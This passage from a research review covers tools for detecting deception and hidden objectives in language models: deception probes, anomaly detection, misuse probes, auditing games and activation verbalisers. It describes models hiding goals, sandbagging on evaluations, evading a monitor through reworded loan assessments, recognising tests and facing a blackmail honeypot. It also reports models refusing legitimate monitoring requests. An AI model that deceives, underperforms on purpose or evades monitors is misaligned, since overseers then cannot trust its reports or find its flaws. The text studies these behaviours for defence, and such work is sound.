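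A language model that read the chain of thought was best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only answers in which the tested model's reasoning mentioned its secret, which gave this detector an advantage.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four possible reasons why deception probes are fragile. The model may represent deception along a single direction that is easy to mask, or along several directions, of which a probe captures only some. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies deception, such as the model's uncertainty, or its training examples may have been too narrow. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different types of deception, which would help if there are several directions. More varied examples would help if the training data were too narrow,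 but when Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied training set, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Larger probes and much more data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success by using more data and a larger probe. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. For instance, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The labels don't depend on which model produced the text, so researchers can reuse the data for any model. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

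Researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing an ordinary task, such as maintaining software. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a harmful side task without telling the user. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and subtracted one probe score from the other. This removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

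In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did. Adding training data kept improving the probes, up to the full dataset.

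The comparison favoured the probes in some ways. The text monitors could not see the agent's chain of thought, and several leading commercial models refused too many of the monitoring requests to compete. The researchers also set each detector's threshold using the test data, which a developer could not do. The agents had been told to carry out the side task, so the experiment doesn't test sabotage without such instructions.

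Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could identify from the text, because two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal and only one of them had the goal. Seven of the eight models in this test came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms on maths. However, comparing the model's output probabilities of admitting and denying a lie, which requires no activations, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

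One of the eight models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users who wanted to rent computer chips, but only if the system prompt said they were enterprise customers. When the model denied this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When it denied the goal to a customer on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, so if a developer had questioned the model only as a free user, the probe would have missed almost all of them.

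### Why most alarms can be false

A probe's recall can fall steeply at the low false-positive rates that a monitor needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers replayed records of Gemini agents through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on its activations to detect when the agents had falsified something. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall fell from 56.8% at a false-positive rate of 2% to 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

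Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe has the recall of 73.2% that Cooney and colleagues measured:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 73 | 9,999 |

Only 73 of the 10,072 alarms are real, or about one in 138. In general, if p is the proportion of answers that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

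share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Perfect recall would only raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.7% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%. The problem is worse for agents because a monitor may check every step. If each step of an honest 50-step task had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, about 40% of such tasks would raise at least one.

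The probe is still useful as a first filter. An answer it flags is about 70 times as likely to be deceptive as an answer picked at random, and only about 10,000 answers are left to examine. If a slower second check caught 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, about 66 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which people could investigate. But if the second check tends to wrongly flag the same honest answers as the probe, many more false alarms will remain.

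### Flagging an unusual route

All of these probes require examples of bad behaviour, or at least a contrast that stands in for it, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection needs only trusted examples. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". If a model normally reaches its answers by one internal process, an answer it reaches by a different one deserves suspicion, even if nobody knows what is wrong with it.

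*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives a simple version. Its models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. The trusted data are easy questions with Alice's name. For each question, the researchers list the outputs of probes at every layer, then work out the average list and how the entries vary together. They score a new list x by its Mahalanobis distance from the average μ:

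distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary, individually and together. Suppose there are only two layers, whose probe outputs each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two outputs is 0.8.

| Difference from the average | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 3.2 |

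The second case is closer to the average, but it gets the higher anomaly score because the layers moved in opposite directions, which they rarely do on trusted data. The main test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Developers would face a similar task, since they may be able to verify only the easy answers.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed several methods that estimate how much different parts of the network contribute to an output. These estimates should reveal more about how the network produced the output than raw activations do. The methods detected the anomalies very well on many tasks but not all, and none consistently beat simpler methods that use only activations. Judging a whole batch of new inputs together worked better than judging them one at a time.

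When EleutherAI switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same training, detection became much worse on every kind of task except arithmetic. Llama still made Bob's mistakes, though somewhat less consistently. The best explanation was that Llama's average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together. The detectors therefore seem to need a large gap between activations in the two conditions, as the sleeper-agent probes did. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

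Other problems would remain even with a better distance measure. A harmless question in an unfamiliar language can produce unusual activations and raise a false alarm. If a model was already deceptive on the trusted data, the detector would treat that deception as normal.

### Misuse probes in production

Probes have made the most practical progress against misuse, partly because experts can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for something harmful. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes built for their own products.

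In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mainly on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts of code, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request inserted somewhere. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99.1% of these requests.

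For example, suppose each token of a ten-token harmful request scores 8, every other token scores −1, and a positive average across the prompt raises an alarm. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 3.5. In a 1,000-token prompt, it is −0.91, so the request raises no alarm.

Taking the highest average over any ten tokens would give 8 in both cases. But a long prompt has far more harmless passages that could score highly by chance. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest moving average of the linear probe's scores, they caught nearly all the long attacks but wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Their preferred design, the "rolling attention" probe, learns how much weight to give each token within a ten-token window and uses the score of the highest-scoring window. The table gives error rates for these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text.

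| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
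| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the length problem but did little against the attacks in the last column, which another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Even the text-reading model missed a fifth of those attacks. The rolling attention probe also missed about a quarter of the conversations that became malicious only after several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

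Kramár and colleagues compared detectors on a single scale that gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. By this measure, the rolling attention probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also combined the two, so that the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe sent on 8% of prompts, the combined error was lower than for either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

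*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe for Anthropic's system that aims to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe uses activations from every layer of Claude as it writes each token of its reply. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the start of a harmful exchange is often harmless, so the researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single spike would not count, and they gave most weight to the tokens where the average was highest. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

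When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores in nearly equal parts. On a collection of earlier jailbreaks, the combined score did better than either detector alone. The probe's scores agreed less with the language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other, so the probe evidently picked up something different. A second check has to pick up something different from the first to remove its false alarms.

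In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a system that used a language model on every exchange. This saving was the main gain, because the older systems refused a similar share of traffic in the same paper's comparison, between 0.036% and 0.073%. An earlier paper had reported a refusal rate of 0.38%.

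The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People paid to attack the system spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testing of the previous generation found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain part of the improvement.

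### What counts as an example of deception

Experts cannot label deception the way they label requests for weapons, because the label depends on why the model said something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle to progress. The most dangerous deception is strategic, meaning that the model acts in order to give someone a false belief. They compare it to a poker player's bluff. By contrast, a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may fool its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden.

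A sleeper agent could be more like the dog. So could a model in another study, which was trained with reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording. Researchers could try to tell which by changing what the model believes about the monitor and checking whether its behaviour changes, but each case needs a separate investigation.

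A further doubt is whether a model instructed to deceive is actually deceiving. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions in a story, with no aim of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that its false answer is sincere. Both objections can be raised against the contrasting prompts used to train deception probes.

One response is to look for statements that the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both do this, accepting that they will miss deception that uses only true statements. They still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney et al. surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to treat the user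 as female, assumed that the user was male in 23% of new situations.

Uncertain labels make a detector's failures hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did worst on a maths model that was supposed to be lying when it denied underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. The researchers conclude that without such an example the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming, in which case the probe was right not to flag the denial. A second method of reading activations gave some support for this. But researchers could explain away almost any missed lie this way unless they have evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from its internals.

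Written reasoning can supply that evidence, and Cooney and colleagues relied on it to check their models. But researchers can include a lie in the tests only if they already have some way of detecting it, which biases the tests towards lies that are easy to detect. The most important lies may leave no trace in the reasoning. Cases from real use are not artificial in the way planted behaviour is, but they are rare and the models' motives are often unclear, as with the coding agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring.

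Smith and colleagues acknowledge that detectors trained on simple deception might generalise to strategic deception, as has happened in other areas of machine learning. Checking this requires examples of strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other evidence, but cannot support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal". They suggest contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected while another tries to catch them. Most of the detectors failed on their own models, even though those models had not been trained against the detectors.

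## Finding hidden behaviour in a trained model

A detector tests for a kind of behaviour that its builders specified in advance. In an audit, investigators examine a finished model to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it, without knowing what kind of flaw to look for. If they find nothing, either the model has no serious flaw or they have missed one, and usually nobody can tell which.

Researchers can score an audit if they plant the flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model organism, which is a model with a known flaw, and another group investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. The researchers then compare the second group's findings with the planted flaw.

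### A model that tries to please its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective so that they could test audits on it. Later experiments have used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same objective, which is to do whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges, and it can have biases.

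*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of the model's training. The first stage trained it on made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These include harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

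An auditor who chats with this model can notice that it often adds chocolate to recipes, but wins only by finding the motive behind its habits. The motive matters for predicting how the model generalises, because a list of 47 odd habits gives no basis for predicting a 48th. An auditor who knew the motive would also check the five preferences that the second stage left out.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the investigation to AI agents. The agents could find the motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating data. A developer may have no such data to find, because the examples that made a real model misaligned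 could be very rare or might not exist as a distinct set.

### Turning activations into words

Someone still has to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means, whereas several newer tools produce words directly. The logit lens, an older method, produces only a list of single tokens. It applies the model's final matrix to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between.

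Anthropic's Jacobian lens also looks for concepts that the model could put into words. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, it revealed a small "workspace" of such concepts, distinct from more automatic processing, that has a causal role in multi-step reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where a certain mountain stands may first have to work out the country, even if it never writes down the country's name. If this account is right, a tool that reads the workspace could expose unstated reasoning but might miss a flaw in the automatic processing.

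An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" It is trained on conversations where researchers already know the answers. For instance, researchers instruct an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from the assistant's activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles did better if they were first trained to reconstruct text from activations. Anthropic has also tested oracles on tasks very unlike their training, including finding misalignment caused by fine-tuning.

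Oracles are convenient if the investigator knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might answer yes because that is plausible, without using any information from the activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, simple changes of wording raised or lowered oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to get past electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

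### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text, without needing questions or labelled answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from the description alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

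Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser tries two descriptions:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A verse that will end with "rabbit" | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.02 |
| A recipe for carrot soup | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |

Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first, which leads to the smaller error. At the same time, ordinary training teaches the reconstructor to get closer to the original from the descriptions it receives. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

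fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from their mean and the average error is 0.03, the fraction explained is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. The two copies of the model could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text while their scores kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

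The descriptions still contain a lot of invented detail. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the NLA's description correctly indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", but also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

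Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims about the input text from false ones. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

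Investigators can test a description by editing it. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made Claude Opus 4.6 finish the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the verses were odd.

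A second edit tested something less obvious than a rhyme. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. Since the edit contained no number for the model to repeat, it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

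### Auditing with and without the training data

To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the reward-pleasing Haiku to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original auditing game. The agent could question Haiku and, depending on the condition, use an SAE, use an NLA or search Haiku's training data. It succeeded if its report established that Haiku knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on general text that did not mention the Oxford study.

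In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not search the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Without one, they found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models.

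How much NLAs helped depended on which training data the agent could also search. When it could search all of Haiku's training data, NLAs raised the success rate further. But when it could search only the data from the first stage, ordinary searching did well and the NLA added nothing. Agents with only the first-stage data also did better than agents with all the data. Those with all the data tended to search the later stages of training, which they expected to be the source of misalignment, and so overlooked the documents about the Oxford study. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

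Even a success rate of 12% to 15% is useful, because an automated audit is easy to repeat. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, ten runs would find it at least once about 75% of the time. But a developer would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and wouldn't know the correct answer to check them against. The benchmark also tests only one model, which is flawed, so it doesn't measure how often the same agents would report flaws in a sound model.

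Two choices made the task easier for the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed it just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through produced text about specific habits but never about reward models, so an investigator who didn't already know where to look could have missed the motive. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of Bricken and colleagues, who also used a different auditor.

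NLAs mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the habits. They also take a lot of compute. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Running one on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long agent transcript to run it on. Anthropic has still used NLAs in pre-release audits, including the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where NLA outputs indicated that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so.

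### Where the knowledge in a description comes from

A fluent description of an activation might draw on information from outside the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ask whether such descriptions contain privileged information, meaning facts about the model's internal state that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs. Suppose a model reads a sentence about Alice, and a verbaliser reports which country she comes from. The model may have represented the country, or the verbaliser may have worked out from the activation that the sentence was about Alice and supplied the country itself.

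They examined two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into another run of a language model, with a prompt that asks for a description, and needs no extra training. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the activations from all the tokens of a text. The researchers tested both methods on six kinds of facts from earlier work, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and compared the results with the same language model's answers from the text alone.

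| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The numbers are average accuracies. Reading activations gave no overall advantage, even though Patchscopes was marked correct if the right answer appeared in any one of many attempts. A verbaliser can therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the model under study.

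A second experiment showed that the activations contain enough of the input for this to happen. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations from all the tokens, the average accuracy was again 0.64. LIT could therefore score well on these questions by recovering the text, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

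The most damaging result came from a test in which the two models had different knowledge. When the verbaliser had information that the model under study lacked, it used that information to make up answers. An auditor could therefore attribute a belief to the wrong model.

These experiments did not include NLAs, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but two results from the work on NLAs bear on the objection. In the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a verbaliser's text gave a direction that changed the model's answers, which should not have happened if the text had been only a guess that the reward mattered. In the auditing experiments, an NLA's description mentioned biased reward models when the prompt only asked for an omelette recipe. An NLA that described only the input could not have produced this.

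The verbaliser's own knowledge is harder to rule out as a source. The verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed Haiku, so it inherited what Haiku had learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this latent knowledge. Whether the words came from the activation or the copied weights may not matter for finding the flaw, since both belong to the model under investigation, but it matters a great deal for a narrower claim, such as that Haiku was thinking about reward models while it wrote this recipe.

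The difference between layers is some evidence that the activation contributed. If the explanations had come only from the verbaliser's prior knowledge, the NLAs at the later layer should have mentioned reward models too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that a verbaliser has less opportunity to add its own inferences because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. They accept that it could in principle describe things the activation does not contain. Its early training adds to this worry, because it used summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote by imagining what a language model would be attending to.

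A better test would use a verbaliser that hasn't been trained on the secret. Using an unrelated model is difficult. When Ministral read Llama's activations using LIT, accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.20 on the six kinds of facts, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. But NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of one model, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Researchers could train an NLA on a version of Haiku that had not yet been trained on text about the Oxford study, then use it on the flawed version. If the descriptions still mentioned biased reward models, the information would have to come from the activations.

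### Comparing neurons before and after training

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned version. In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme published a comparison of this kind that looks at individual neurons. They used it, among other things, to check unlearning, a family of techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities.

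Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

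That measurement needs only output probabilities. The neurons helped explain why the test scores had fallen. With the unlearning methods that scored best, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the model's calculation of the answer. The researchers compare this to a backdoor triggered by the subject of the text. With other methods, including gradient ascent, the model still seemed to calculate the answer in its middle layers but suppressed it in its late layers, and the damage extended to unrelated text.

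In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and that the recovery was partial. This is causal evidence that the altered neurons were blocking knowledge the models still had.

The 14 of 23 figure counts models, so it is not a failure rate for unlearning techniques. The study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, and it does not prove that complete removal is impossible. But other evidence also suggests that unlearning is often superficial. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites studies that recovered supposedly forgotten facts by translating the question, using adversarial prompts, or briefly retraining the model on unrelated text.

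Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start of training. Anthropic has tried this with a method called GRAM, which puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own module of the network. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject. Further training on a small amount of malicious data restored little more of the ability than it gave a model that had never been trained on the subject. An unlearning technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, which was easy to restore. The experiments covered models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

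### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that retains knowledge it was trained to forget looks much like one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists superficial unlearning as one way developers might accidentally cause sandbagging.

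In AISI's game, a red team produced five models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two were sandbaggers, trained to do badly on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The password made it possible to verify which models were sandbagging, since a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it on at least one task. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave them distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or what the passwords were.

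In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model benign would have got three right. The team missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

Tests of the models' outputs failed largely because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Deliberate mistakes may give a model away, but these sandbaggers made the mistakes of a model that really can't do the task. Prompting didn't expose them either. Such methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice game, where the red team had made little effort to hide anything.

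The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, which the other methods had not done. But they also raised false alarms on benign models with distracting habits, and the red team's changes seemed to interfere with training the probes. The blue team therefore had contradictory evidence and no reliable way to decide which to trust. Taylor and colleagues call the probes promising but warn that simple versions are vulnerable to behaviour that the red team plants.

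In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of an evaluation question restored a sandbagger's full performance on that evaluation, but demonstrations from evaluations on which the models weren't sandbagging did not work. Training exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. However, it sometimes improved benign models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training was therefore more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

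Removing the underperformance may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this in the short term. To find out whether the model was hiding something, the developer still needs a way to tell a concealed ability from a newly learned one. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs, probes built for sandbagging, and fuzzing. All three showed some promise, but the researchers already knew the answers by then, and they found no strong evidence that these methods would have won the game.

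### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

As with Anthropic's sleeper agents, planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a model on a small amount of specialised data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this training creates strong biases in the activations, which they could interpret to find out what the data was about. A method that finds planted flaws might therefore be detecting only the effects of narrow training.

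The hidden objective in Haiku is also easier to find because the documents about the Oxford study gave the model an explanation of its own behaviour that included the term "reward model". An NLA could then pick up those words. A model that learned to please its graders through ordinary reinforcement learning might have the same habits without any such explanation, and there may be no single motive to find.

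Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. AISI's red team trained its models directly to evade detection, as a malicious developer might, which is a severe test for methods meant to find flaws that arise by accident. Because of this training, the models had no need to reason about underperforming in their chain of thought, where a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal what it was doing. But such a model might also adapt to the investigators' attempts to expose it, which a password lock cannot do. Taylor and colleagues think the lock may also be easier to overcome with training than a tendency that grew out of a model's own goals. So the blue team's failures and successes don't translate directly into a detection rate for natural sandbagging, and ten models and one blue team would be too few to estimate one.

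Testing on a wider range of model organisms would reduce the risk that methods work on only one kind of flaw. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, and an open replication of the reward-pleasing model. It has also developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Anthropic says the adapters generalise to models fine-tuned in very different ways. However, researchers deliberately introduced the flaws in all of these models.

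The unlearned models are closer to a natural case. Their developers wanted to remove knowledge but apparently hid much of it instead in 14 of the 23 models, and investigators could still check the result against the original model. Auditors could also investigate models trained on the ordinary-looking datasets that Ye and colleagues collected, without seeing the data. The side effects of those datasets are already known, so the auditors' findings could be checked. This would test whether the tools can find a flaw that has a harmless-looking cause and isn't described in any text the model has read.

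## Interpretability in release decisions and incident investigations

A developer auditing a model before release has no planted flaw to compare its findings with. It has to decide how far to trust its own tests, and internal evidence can help with that even if it reveals no hidden goal. Anthropic used internal evidence for this purpose with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did very well on alignment tests in 2025 but often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025).

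### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers first looked for what had changed inside the model during training. They compared how strongly SAE features responded at different points in training to honeypot prompts, which are artificial scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. Both responded to a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

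A feature can grow during training without affecting behaviour, so the researchers steered against these features while the model worked through the scenarios. They also steered against directions made from pairs of contrasting sentences. In one pair, the first sentence described the assistant as an AI in a simulated test conversation and the second as an AI talking to a user.

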